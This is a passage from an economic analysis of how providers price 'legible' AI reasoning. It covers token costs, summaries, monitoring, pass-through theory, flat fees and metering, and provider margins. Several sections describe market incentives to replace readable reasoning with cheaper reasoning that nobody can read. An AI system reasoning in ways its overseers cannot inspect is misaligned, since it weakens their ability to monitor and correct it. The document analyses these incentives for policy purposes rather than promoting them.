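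Switching to a cheaper model partway through has a different drawback. Only Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 can read Fable 5.2's reasoning. If the claims program used Fable for the first question and Claude Opus 5.5 for the rest, Anthropic would drop the earlier reasoning and stop charging for it. The software firm would save on input costs, but Opus might have to redo some of Fable's work.

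OpenAI, too, seems to be moving toward keeping reasoning between turns. Its guide for GPT-5.5 describes reasoning tokens as discarded between turns, although the model needs them back while it uses tools. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "persisted reasoning", which carries reasoning from one request to the next, as a feature of the newer models. Kept reasoning presumably counts as input there too.

Providers have also started to charge for the memory that caching takes up. GPT-6.2 Astra customers pay $10 per million tokens to cache text for 30 minutes and $20 to cache it for 12 hours. From 12 January 2027, Google will charge for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, so customers will be billed separately for a cost of long reasoning that Google now absorbs on those two models.

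### Asking for the reasoning in the answer

Because the full reasoning stays hidden, some customers ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer, and so pay for both the reasoning and the explanation. Suppose the insurer wants a written justification for every claims decision, and the software firm asks Claude for 1,000 tokens of explanation on top of the 300-token answer. Fable 5.2 still generates its 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning first, and the explanation adds $0.04 per question, or $40,000 for a million questions. This is two thirds of the legibility overhead. An explanation as long as the original reasoning would add $0.18 and nearly double the bill per question, from $0.192 to $0.372.

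An explanation written after the reasoning has finished may also be weaker evidence than the reasoning itself, because the model can leave out a doubt or tidy up a step. Customers can't compare the two because they never see the original reasoning. The free summary is at least based on that reasoning, so a customer who only needs the gist has little reason to buy a long explanation.

Anthropic discourages attempts to get the reasoning this way. On its recent Fable, Opus and Sonnet models, a request to draw out the internal reasoning in the answer may end in a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". An insurer can still ask why a claim fails under the terms of a policy, since that is a question about the claim. But the software firm would have to word its request carefully, and it can't count on getting the model's original reasoning however much it pays.

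Customers of some cheaper models can avoid paying for both hidden reasoning and a readable explanation. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, they can turn hidden reasoning off at some or all effort settings and ask the model to work through the problem in its answer. They can then read every token they pay for, much as DeepSeek's R1 customers could. Whether the answers are as good depends on the task. Customers of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can't use this method because they can't turn reasoning off.

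### What stays off the invoice

Customers who pay by the token are billed for two of the four parts of the legibility overhead, the extra tokens and the re-reading of them. The other two, summaries and monitoring, don't appear on the bill, so the provider pays for them, at least at first.

At Fable's output rate, the 940-token summary estimated in the previous section would cost nearly 4 cents, a substantial addition to a 19-cent answer. Producing it probably costs Anthropic much less, because a different model writes the summary and doesn't need to be nearly as capable as Fable. Charging customers for the summary would also be hard to defend, because Anthropic offers it in place of the original reasoning for its own purposes, which it describes as preventing misuse. OpenAI's summaries are also optional, and its price list has no separate charge for them, though some customers have to verify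 their organisation first.

OpenAI's price list has no charge for monitoring GPT-6 Astra either. Anthropic keeps data from the Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. For business customers who don't want it to hold their data, Anthropic is preparing a version in which automated monitors check prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems. Those customers would presumably pay for the storage themselves, so that part of the monitoring cost wouldn't appear on Anthropic's invoice.

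A provider can still recover these costs through its general price. The $40 rate has to cover much more than generating tokens, and customers can't tell how much of it goes to summaries or monitors. A customer who never requests a summary pays the same rate as one who always does. Providers may therefore spread the costs they absorb on individual requests across everyone who uses the model.

### When Google charged extra for thinking

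For part of 2025, Google charged more for output from Gemini 2.5 Flash when the model's reasoning mode, called thinking, was on. A June 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* lists output without thinking at $0.60 per million tokens and has a separate row for output with thinking. A copy of Google's price list on Apidog, a software documentation site, gives the price with thinking as $3.50. The higher rate covered the answer as well as the reasoning, so turning thinking on made each token of the answer nearly six times as expensive.

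Google later replaced both prices with a single price of $2.50 and raised the input price from $0.15 to $0.30. The table shows how this changed the cost of a million requests of different kinds. The first three kinds have 1,000 tokens of input per request, and the last has a long document attached.

| Request | Two prices | One price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-token answer, no reasoning | $330 | $1,050 | +218% |
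| Same answer with 3,000 reasoning tokens | $11,700 | $8,550 | −27% |
| Same answer with 4,500 reasoning tokens | $16,950 | $12,300 | −27% |
| 50,000 input tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens, 300-token answer | $19,050 | $23,250 | +22% |

All customers who never used reasoning paid more, since both of their prices went up. Most customers who always used it paid less. The exceptions were those whose input was more than about 6.7 times as long as the reasoning and answer combined, because the higher input price then outweighed the saving on output. A firm that sent a mixture of the first two kinds of request in the table paid less overall if at least 19% of those requests used reasoning.

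Computing costs alone do not easily explain the old price gap, because the same model generated the tokens in both modes and a reasoning token takes about as much computing as an answer token. Long outputs take up more memory, which could justify part of the difference, but Google may also have expected customers with hard problems to pay more. Under the old prices, adding 3,000 reasoning tokens to a 300-token answer multiplied the price of the output by 64, because there were 11 times as many tokens and each was billed at 5.8 times the rate. Under the single price, the same addition multiplied it by 11.

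The change also made readable reasoning cheaper. The price of an extra 1,500 reasoning tokens per question fell from $5,250 to $3,750 per million questions. Customers who wanted no reasoning paid more than before, which looks like a subsidy for those who did. But Google also raised the input price, so it may have decided that the model was too cheap overall, and the prices alone don't show how much of the increase went towards reasoning.

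OpenAI's prices have converged in a similar way, but across models instead of within one. Its September 2026 price list still includes its first reasoning model, o1, at $60 per million output tokens. That is six times the price of GPT-4o, a model from the same year that doesn't reason before answering. The later reasoning model o3 costs $8, the same as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason. Using o3 therefore costs more than using GPT-4.1 only because of the length of its reasoning.

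No Gemini model with reasoning now has a separate output price for thinking, and neither do the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's price list for developers describes output prices as "including thinking tokens". Alibaba also had two output prices for its Qwen-Plus model in 2025, charging $1.20 per million tokens without thinking and $4 with it.

OpenAI's September price list kept a trace of the old distinction in its charges for a preview version of its web search tool. With a reasoning model, 1,000 searches cost $10, and the customer also paid for the model to read the results. With other models, 1,000 searches cost $25 and reading the results was free. The standard version had one price for all models.

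OpenAI has also charged more for "pro" versions of its models, which it recommends for the hardest problems when the customer can wait. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $180 per million output tokens, six times as much as plain GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its price list, but a pro model may do extra computing that isn't included in the token count. This practice may be fading too. According to TrustList, OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists a pro version of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as the ordinary one.

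### Price per token and price per task

Charging one price for all output makes models' list prices easy to compare, but those prices don't always show which model will cost less to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) ran 8 reasoning models on 9 tasks and compared their actual costs with their list prices. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Most of these reversals disappeared when the researchers subtracted the cost of reasoning tokens. The subtraction was only a calculation, since the models would have given worse answers without reasoning, but it suggests that the main cause was how much each model reasoned.

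Such reversals could easily happen at December's prices. Output from Gemini 4 Carbon costs half as much per token as output from Claude Fable 5.2, so on output alone Carbon costs more if it uses more than twice as many tokens. For the clerk's question, that means more than 9,600 tokens against Fable's 4,800. Hydrogen would have to use more than 5.3 times as many tokens as Fable to cost more. That is plausible, since among the twelve open models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the wordiest wrote more than eight times as much as the most concise.

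A model with a higher price per token can likewise cost less to use. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had a lower estimated cost per task than earlier models, despite its higher token price, because it needed far fewer output tokens in several evaluations. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI similarly tells subscribers that the newer models use fewer output tokens, which lets subscribers get more done within their usage limits. These are OpenAI's claims about its own products, and a customer with a different kind of task could find the opposite.

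Astra also raises the question of how providers would charge for reasoning that nobody can read. It launched at $50 per million output tokens, when GPT-5.6 Sol had a promotional price of $20. If Astra uses loops, as The Information reported, each of its tokens may take more computing than the text shows, and a provider can recover that cost only by charging more per token. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's price is due to loops, since a larger model also costs more to run and a better one can command a higher price.

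The $60,000 in the clerk's example therefore depends not only on the assumed length but also on the illegible setup selling at the same $40 per million tokens. A provider that could do the work in 3,300 tokens wouldn't have to pass on the saving. If it charged about $58 per million, the software firm would pay as much as it does for 4,800 readable tokens at $40.

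## Why the party billed may not bear the cost

In the running example, legible reasoning adds $60,000 to the software firm's monthly bill, but the firm loses less than that if the provider cuts its price or the insurer ends up paying more. Economists distinguish billing incidence (who receives the invoice) from economic incidence (who ends up poorer once prices and purchases have adjusted).

According to the economic theory of taxes, who is billed for a tax in a competitive market doesn't affect how much of it the buyer and the seller each bear. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $5 and the government introduces a tax of $1 a loaf. If the baker has to pay it, the price might rise to $5.80, which leaves the baker with $4.80. If the shopper has to pay it, the shelf price falls to $4.80 and the shopper still spends $5.80 in total. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013), the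 main modern treatment, extends this result to monopolies and to markets with a few sellers. By the same reasoning, it should make little difference in the end whether a provider charges a separate fee per token for monitoring or covers the cost through its general token price.

### How a competitive market splits a cost

The pass-through rate is the change in price divided by the change in cost that caused it. For the bread, it is 0.8, because the shopper pays 80 cents more for each $1 of tax. In a competitive market, where no buyer or seller is large enough to set the price, the rate depends on two elasticities, one for buyers and one for sellers. Each is the percentage by which the quantity they buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1%, written here as a positive number.

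*pass-through rate = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, the rate is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. The formula holds because purchases must equal sales. Shoppers pay 80 cents more per loaf and cut their purchases in proportion to 1 × 80, while bakers receive 20 cents less and cut their sales in proportion to 4 × 20, so both fall by the same amount. If the elasticities were reversed, bakers would bear 80 cents and shoppers 20, because the side that responds less to price bears more of the cost.

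### When sellers can set the price

A monopolist sets the price that earns it the most profit, and how much of a cost increase it passes on depends on how demand changes with price. Suppose a company would have no customers at $100 and gains one for every dollar it takes off the price (linear demand). If each customer costs $20 to serve, the best price is $60, which brings in 40 customers and a profit of $1,600. If the cost rises to $30, the best price is $65, so the company passes on half of the $10 increase.

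The monopolist's profit still falls by $375. Customers lose another $187.50 through the higher price and the purchases they give up. The combined loss is $562.50, although serving the remaining 35 customers costs only $350 more than before. Weyl and Fabinger show that, in general, a monopolist bears the whole of a small cost increase, and its customers' losses are additional.

Pass-through can also be greater than one. Suppose that every 1% increase in price loses the company 2% of its sales, however high the price already is. This is a constant elasticity of 2, and the most profitable price is then always twice the cost. If the cost rises from $20 to $30, the price rises from $40 to $60, or $2 for each $1. With any constant elasticity above 1, the pass-through rate is the elasticity divided by the elasticity minus one, so an elasticity of 5 gives a rate of 1.25. In the first example, the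 company's profit still falls by a third because it sells so much less.

A few large companies sell AI models, so the market is between competition and monopoly. In one textbook model of such markets, *n* equal companies sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. If demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make, Weyl and Fabinger's formula gives a pass-through rate of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one company, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four.

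### From loaves to tokens

The share of the extra cost that providers pass on to customers is harder to work out because customers pay by the token but want answers. Readable reasoning uses more tokens per answer, though each token costs the same to compute. The share passed on therefore has to be calculated per question.

In the clerk's example, the cheapest setup uses 3,300 output tokens, which cost the software firm $0.132 at $40 per million. If computing costs the provider 40% of the token price, or $16 per million, the extra 1,500 tokens of legible reasoning cost the provider $0.024 per question. The provider charges the firm $0.06 for them if the token price stays at $40.

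If the pass-through rate is 0.8, the price of a question rises by 0.8 × $0.024, or $0.0192, to $0.1512. At 4,800 tokens per question, the token price is $31.50 per million. The token price has fallen by 21%, but the price of a question has risen by 15%. Both the 40% and the 0.8 are assumptions, not estimates for any real provider, and the table shows how much the result depends on the pass-through rate.

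| Pass-through rate | What could produce it | Price per question | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider absorbs the whole cost | $0.132 | $27.50 |
| 0.5 | Monopoly with linear demand | $0.144 | $30.00 |
| 0.8 | Four equal rivals with linear demand | $0.1512 | $31.50 |
| 1 | The provider adds exactly its extra cost | $0.156 | $32.50 |
| 2.5 | Monopoly with a constant elasticity of about 1.67 | $0.192 | $40.00 |

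Keeping the token price unchanged passes on 2.5 times the extra cost. If the provider passes on less than that, the token price falls, and a customer who looks only at the price list would think legible reasoning came with a discount. A provider may keep the price unchanged deliberately. A monopolist facing constant elasticity of demand charges a fixed multiple of its cost, so it has no reason to change the token price when a token costs no more to compute than before.

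At a pass-through rate of 0.8, a million questions a month cost the software firm $19,200 more, not $60,000, and the provider absorbs $4,800. If the firm then passes half of its increase on to the insurer, each pays $9,600. These figures leave out any business that the provider or the firm loses by charging more.

The simple formulas are also exact only for small changes, but legible reasoning raises the computing cost of the clerk's question by 45%. For a change that large, Weyl and Fabinger average the pass-through rate over the whole increase, weighting it by the quantity sold at each step. The 0.8 used here represents that average.

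### The incentive to sell more tokens

The provider charges $40 per million tokens and spends $16 producing them, so it keeps $24. On each question, it earns $0.036 from the 1,500 extra tokens, or $36,000 a month from the software firm. It would earn just as much if those tokens were repetition or dead ends. As long as customers choose models by the price per token, the provider profits from longer reasoning.

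Most of that profit disappears if customers compare the cost of whole tasks. If a rival gives equally good answers for $0.1512 each, the software firm saves $40,800 a month by switching. But the firm has to measure the cost per task itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices.

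A change in how text is divided into tokens can have the same effect as longer reasoning. The investor Tom Tunguz quotes Simon Willison, who counted 1.46 times as many tokens for the same text after Anthropic made such a change to Claude. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, acknowledged that Anthropic had raised usage limits "to make up for it". That helped people whose plans had limits, but not customers who paid by the token.

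OpenAI advertises a low cost per task for its cheaper models as well as for Astra. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it describes its small model Luna as matching the best models of a year earlier for about 6% of the cost per task. In *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), it adds that every generation since GPT-5 has aimed to do longer tasks with fewer tokens. A company that only wanted to sell tokens would have little reason to advertise these savings, so at least some customers must be comparing total costs.

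This kind of comparison discourages padding, but it would also favor a provider that found a cheaper way to reason illegibly. Suppose a provider could answer the clerk's question with 3,300 tokens of unreadable reasoning and charged $0.14. It would undercut a rival charging $0.1512 for an answer with legible reasoning, and would keep $0.0872 after computing costs, compared with the rival's $0.0744. Customers who couldn't see the reasoning in either case would have little reason to refuse the lower price.

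### One provider or all of them

How much of the cost customers pay depends heavily on how many providers face it. In the textbook model with four equal companies, the price rises by 80% of the added cost if all four face it, but by only 20% of it if just one does.

| Who has the extra $0.024 per question | Rise in market price | Cost left with a legible provider |
|---|---|---|
| All four providers | $0.0192 | $0.0048 |
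| One provider | $0.0048 | $0.0192 |

The lone provider also loses sales, and its three rivals gain because they receive the higher price without the higher cost. A developer that insisted on legible reasoning while others abandoned it would pay most of the extra cost out of profit. An agreement or a law covering all providers would move most of the cost to customers. The economic model assumes customers regard the four products as interchangeable. A provider whose customers strongly prefer its product could pass on more than 0.2 of the extra cost.

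No company is known to sell a general-purpose model with unreadable reasoning that is cheaper and equally good, so for now keeping reasoning readable puts no provider at a cost disadvantage. That would change once a company started selling such a model.

A shortage of computing also changes who bears the cost. The mid-2026 commentary *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing* argued that Anthropic was using high prices for Claude Fable 5 to ration scarce capacity. Sellers who can't change their output normally bear all of a tax, but longer reasoning differs from a tax because it uses up the scarce capacity itself. If providers can generate only a fixed number of tokens, going from 3,300 to 4,800 tokens per question means they can answer 31% fewer questions, and customers have to bid against each other for the remaining capacity.

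If every question needed the longer reasoning and demand for answers had an elasticity of 0.5, the price of a question would rise from $0.132 to about $0.28, and the token price from $40 to about $58, so the chips' owners would gain from the overhead. With an elasticity of 1, the token price would stay the same, and above 1 it would fall. A chip shortage also weakens a provider's incentive to pad the reasoning, because when its chips are already busy, it can only sell extra tokens to one customer by turning away another.

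The commentary predicted that token prices would rise with consumption for several years. But by December Anthropic had cut the output price of its Fable models by a fifth, so either the shortage had eased or competition mattered more than the shortage.

### How buyers respond to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurements of demand in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using records from the marketplace OpenRouter and from Microsoft's cloud. They estimated price sensitivity using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often host the same model at different prices, so comparing hosts avoids distortion from differences between models.

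| What the estimate takes into account | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Changes over time that affect all models | 0.55 |
| Also lasting differences between models | 1.08 |
| Also daily changes in each model's popularity, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The researchers prefer the last estimate, in which a host that cuts its price by 10% gets roughly 11% more tokens. The statistical margin of error allows for an elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.5. An 11% increase is low for a product that is nominally identical across hosts. Demirer and colleagues also found surprisingly large price differences between hosts of the same model, which suggests that a host with higher costs could charge more and keep many of its customers.

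A cheaper host may take most of its new demand from other hosts, so demand in the whole market must be less elastic than 1.11. If the market demand elasticity were 0.5 and the supply elasticity were 2, the competitive formula would give a pass-through rate of 0.8, but nobody has a good estimate of either elasticity. Buyers may also react more over a year than over the days the study measures, because it takes time to find new uses for a cheaper model.

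The estimate is hard to apply to the clerk's question for several reasons. It uses input prices, but customers pay for reasoning as output. OpenRouter's software often picks the host automatically, partly by price, so some of the sensitivity to price comes from the software rather than from customers. Developers of closed models, such as Claude, set nearly uniform prices across hosts, so the method can't be used for the models with the most expensive reasoning. Most importantly, the estimate is based on changes in the price per token. Longer reasoning can raise the price of an answer without changing the token price, and a customer may take weeks to notice.

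OpenRouter's users differ widely in how much they care about price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and people running routine software pipelines move to cheap models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, people working on search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, and people translating text paid $0.17. Weyl and Fabinger expect higher pass-through for products whose value varies widely between buyers, and language models seem to fit that description. Although this doesn't measure pass-through, it is a reason to take rates above one half seriously, even for a provider with few competitors.

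### How readily buyers switch

Changing models is technically easy and often takes one line of code, but most businesses don't switch frequently. More than half of the firms in the Microsoft data used a single model in any given month. The share using several doubled in two years, from about 25% to 50%, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms using several models were mainly experimenting.

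*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. The two studies' findings differ but are compatible, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy and attracts start-ups, while Microsoft's cloud has more established companies.

Changes in use after a new release can suggest which models customers treat as substitutes. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had launched earlier that month without visibly reducing token use on other models, so it seems to have created new demand. These comparisons cover about 20 days before and after each launch, and other events in that time could have affected use. But they are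 consistent with Anthropic's customers comparing Claude mainly with other versions of Claude, which would make it easier for Anthropic to pass on a cost that its competitors didn't face.

Open-weight models are the obvious threat to that room. In 2025, they cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens, which rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, fell back to 25% by December. Buyers of closed models were evidently paying for something benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, privacy, support or a familiar name.

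Customers can also switch models abruptly. Vercel runs a service that passes requests from companies' applications to AI models. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026), DeepSeek's share of the service's tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% in May 2026, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. In June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), open-weight models as a group handled 29% of tokens for just under 4% of the money, which makes their tokens about a tenth of the price of closed models' tokens on average. Anthropic's share of spending had grown from 61% to 65% in May, so customers were moving bulk work to cheap models and keeping the expensive ones for more important work.

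### The price cuts of 2026

In 2025, developers of closed models usually set a price at launch and kept it. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. If a closed model began reasoning for longer after launch, for instance because customers gave it harder problems, the customers paid the full token price for all the extra text. This corresponds to the pass-through rate of 2.5 in the clerk's example.

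Prices changed much more in 2026. The table gives output prices per million tokens, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements and a timeline in data scientist Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna cut | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra cut | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol cut, as a promotion | $30.00 | $20.00 |
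| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds Opus 5 | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds Fable 5.1 | $50.00 | $40.00 |

Some price cuts don't show up in output prices. Anthropic kept input and output prices the same from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 but cut the price of reading cached text by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made coding agents 70 to 75% cheaper to run, because they re-read the whole conversation at every step. For these agents, the price of keeping long reasoning in the conversation could matter more than the price of generating it.

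Both companies described the September releases as passing efficiency savings on to customers, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, described a price war that was reducing the companies' ability to profit. These explanations are compatible, since competition is usually why a company shares its savings. But they have different implications for who bears the legibility overhead. A provider that cuts prices because its costs have fallen may raise them when costs go up, while one that cuts prices to match a rival may have to absorb the increase.

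The 80% cut to Luna's price looks too large to be explained by cost savings alone. OpenAI reported a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. If the two are separate, together they reduce costs by roughly 30%. OpenAI had made other improvements that it didn't quantify, but it left the price of its strongest model, Sol, unchanged that day. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on quality and cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

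*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model in which customers who value AI least adopt a cheap open-source rival, those who value it most stay with the premium seller, and the seller does best by cutting prices for those in between. As the model predicts, OpenAI cut prices in July on its small and mid-range models but not on its most expensive one. By December, however, the top models had become cheaper too, which suggests that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic also mattered.

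Outsiders can't estimate the pass-through rate for legible reasoning from any of these price cuts, because they can't see providers' costs, and because costs, model quality and competition all changed together. A good test would measure how the price of a task changed after a provider lengthened a model's reasoning without changing its answers, for reasons unrelated to competition.

Average prices are even less informative. On Vercel's service, the average price of a token rose by almost 20% in May, and customers bought 20% more tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July the average price fell by 13.6% while spending grew by 37%. Customers therefore bought nearly 60% more tokens. If these changes showed how buyers respond to price, the July figures would imply an elasticity above 3, and the May figures would imply that people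 buy more when prices rise.

Vercel's *Which AI model should you pay for* attributes the changes in average cost to customers choosing a different mix of models, not to changes in list prices. The software firm could lower its own average cost the same way, by sending easy claims to Gemini 4 Hydrogen and keeping Fable for the hard ones. Its bill would fall without any provider absorbing any of the cost of readable reasoning.

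## When sellers absorb the cost: flat fees and cloud margins

Longer reasoning uses more computing, which brings in more revenue when a provider charges by the token but only lowers its margin when it charges a flat monthly fee. Many companies sell both ways. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from a private research firm, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 or $200, alongside the token prices that software developers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions, or 21% of its revenue, and the rest from usage-based sales.

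### A subscriber whose reasoning grows by half

Suppose a Claude Pro subscriber asks 200 questions a month, each as hard as the insurance clerk's. With 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 answer tokens per question, Claude generates 660,000 tokens a month. If the reasoning grows by half, to 4,500 tokens per question, the monthly total rises to 960,000. The table uses the earlier assumption that a million output tokens cost the provider $16 in computing, and it excludes input costs.

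| Per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $10.56 | $15.36 | +$4.80 |
| Provider's margin on a $20 flat fee | $9.44 | $4.64 | −$4.80 |
| Provider's margin at $40 per million tokens | $15.84 | $23.04 | +$7.20 |

A 50% increase in reasoning roughly halves the margin on the flat fee. The plan starts to lose money when a subscriber uses 1.25 million tokens a month, which takes about 380 questions with the shorter reasoning and about 260 with the longer.

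A subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for another question, so has no financial reason to stop asking. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it much more than expected.

Flat plans can make money if enough subscribers use them lightly. Someone who asks 20 questions a month costs the provider $1.06 with the shorter reasoning and $1.54 with the longer. If nine such people subscribe for every one who asks 200 questions, the longer reasoning lowers the margin across all ten only from 90% to 85%. The heavy user's $20 fee covers the computing for the longer reasoning, but the nine light users account for about $166 of the $171 margin. If the heavy user asked enough questions to cost more than $20, the light users' fees would cover the loss.

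Flat fees remove the incentive to pad reasoning, but they strengthen the incentive to replace it with reasoning that people can't read. A provider that charges by the token profits from cheaper reasoning only if it raises its price per token or wins customers with a lower price. A provider that charges a flat fee keeps the whole saving immediately. If it could answer this subscriber's questions with 3,000 tokens of private shorthand instead of 4,500 tokens of English, it would gain $4.80 a month. The subscriber, who never sees the raw reasoning, would notice only that the answers came sooner.

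### What a seller can do about heavy users

The provider can accept the lower margin or change what the subscriber gets for the money. The table shows each option for the same subscriber after the reasoning has grown longer.

| Response | What the subscriber gets | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb it | 200 questions for $20 | The provider, $4.80 a month |
| Limit use to the old 660,000 tokens | 137 questions for $20 | The subscriber, who loses 63 questions |
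| Lower the default effort | 200 questions for $20, with less reasoning | The subscriber, if the answers get worse |
| Send some questions to a cheaper model | 200 questions for $20, some from a weaker model | The subscriber, if those questions needed the stronger one |
| Sell credits beyond the limit | 200 questions for $32 | The heavy user, $12 a month |
| Meter everything | 200 questions for $38.40, plus any seat fee | Each user, in proportion to tokens |
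| Raise the flat fee | 200 questions for more than $20 | All subscribers, including light users |

Credits make the longer reasoning profitable again. The 300,000 extra tokens cost the provider $4.80, and it charges $12 for them at $40 per million.

Longer reasoning uses up a customer's allowance sooner if the usage limit counts tokens or computing, but the provider pays for it if the limit counts questions. In June 2025, Microsoft's GitHub gave subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, a monthly allowance of "premium requests" and charged 4 cents for each one beyond it. A question to Claude 3.7 Sonnet used one premium request, or 1.25 with thinking turned on. Customers therefore paid a quarter more for a question with thinking turned on, however long the reasoning was, and GitHub took the risk that it would be long. Anthropic added weekly limits to its paid plans in August 2025.

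Lower effort and cheaper models are harder for a subscriber to detect, because neither changes the bill. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question. A good router saves money without making answers worse, since many questions need no reasoning. But a provider under pressure to protect its margin could set the router to choose the fast model too often, and a subscriber who got a slightly worse answer would have little to compare it with.

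### The move to metering

In 2026 the largest sellers began charging business customers separately for usage. The per-seat fee now often covers only access and some basic features.

Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, with a minimum of 20 seats, and customers pay for usage at the same rates as developers, according to Sacra. These customers therefore pay the full token price of longer reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, customers on seat-based plans also had to buy tokens to use it. Anthropic said this was temporary until supply caught up with demand, but *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply* was sceptical, noting that governments had also described income tax as temporary.

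OpenAI now offers some ChatGPT Enterprise customers contracts that meter chat, its Work agent and the coding tool Codex separately from the seat fee. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026), an analysis for technology chiefs, describes these contracts and a similar change at Microsoft. From 1 December 2026, new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business licences sold through Microsoft's partners come with usage-based billing already on. Existing licences don't change. The flat fee still covers what Microsoft calls "Everyday AI", such as drafting and summarising. Customers use Copilot Credits to pay for "Advanced AI", such as long-running agents.

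The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, which administrators can change. A company with 100 users could therefore spend up to 400,000 credits a month, or $4,000 at the one cent per credit that Microsoft charged in 2025, without anyone raising a limit. The number of credits a task uses depends on the model, the amount of background material, the running time and the tools involved, so longer reasoning should generally cost the customer more, although Microsoft still pays for it in drafting and summarising.

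Microsoft expects the metered part of Frontier to grow. It plans to add more agents and services, and its spending policies cover new ones automatically unless an administrator turns that setting off. Microsoft meters agents because their costs vary enormously from one task to the next, while a person can open a spreadsheet more often without much effect on Microsoft's costs.

Flat fees are not disappearing, however. Anthropic's usage-based sales made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 79% over the first nine months. Those shares imply that subscriptions earned about $3.7 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. The provider still absorbs the cost of longer reasoning for consumers and for small firms on Team plans until they reach a usage limit.

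### Application firms between two price lists

The software firm in the clerk's example pays for every token but charges a flat fee per clerk, so it can lose more from longer reasoning than the model's developer. Suppose it charges insurers $100 a month per clerk and each clerk asks 500 questions a month. The million monthly questions then come from 2,000 clerks, who bring in $200,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, legible reasoning raises the firm's monthly token bill from $132,000 to $192,000, leaving $8,000 instead of $68,000 for salaries and everything else.

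The developer could absorb the extra cost more easily if it sold the claims program itself, because it would pay for computing instead of the list price for tokens. At $16 per million, its computing cost would rise from $52,800 to $76,800, leaving $123,200 of the same $200,000. Longer reasoning therefore favors model developers' own applications over independent ones. Anthropic already competes with some of its customers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal.

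Independent firms can also build on open-weight models. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives it more control over what each answer costs to generate. This also lets Cursor decide how long the reasoning is and whether anyone can read it.

### What Anthropic's filing shows about margins

The best public evidence of what a provider spends on computing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, which leaves a gross margin of about 85%. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) uses the same margin.

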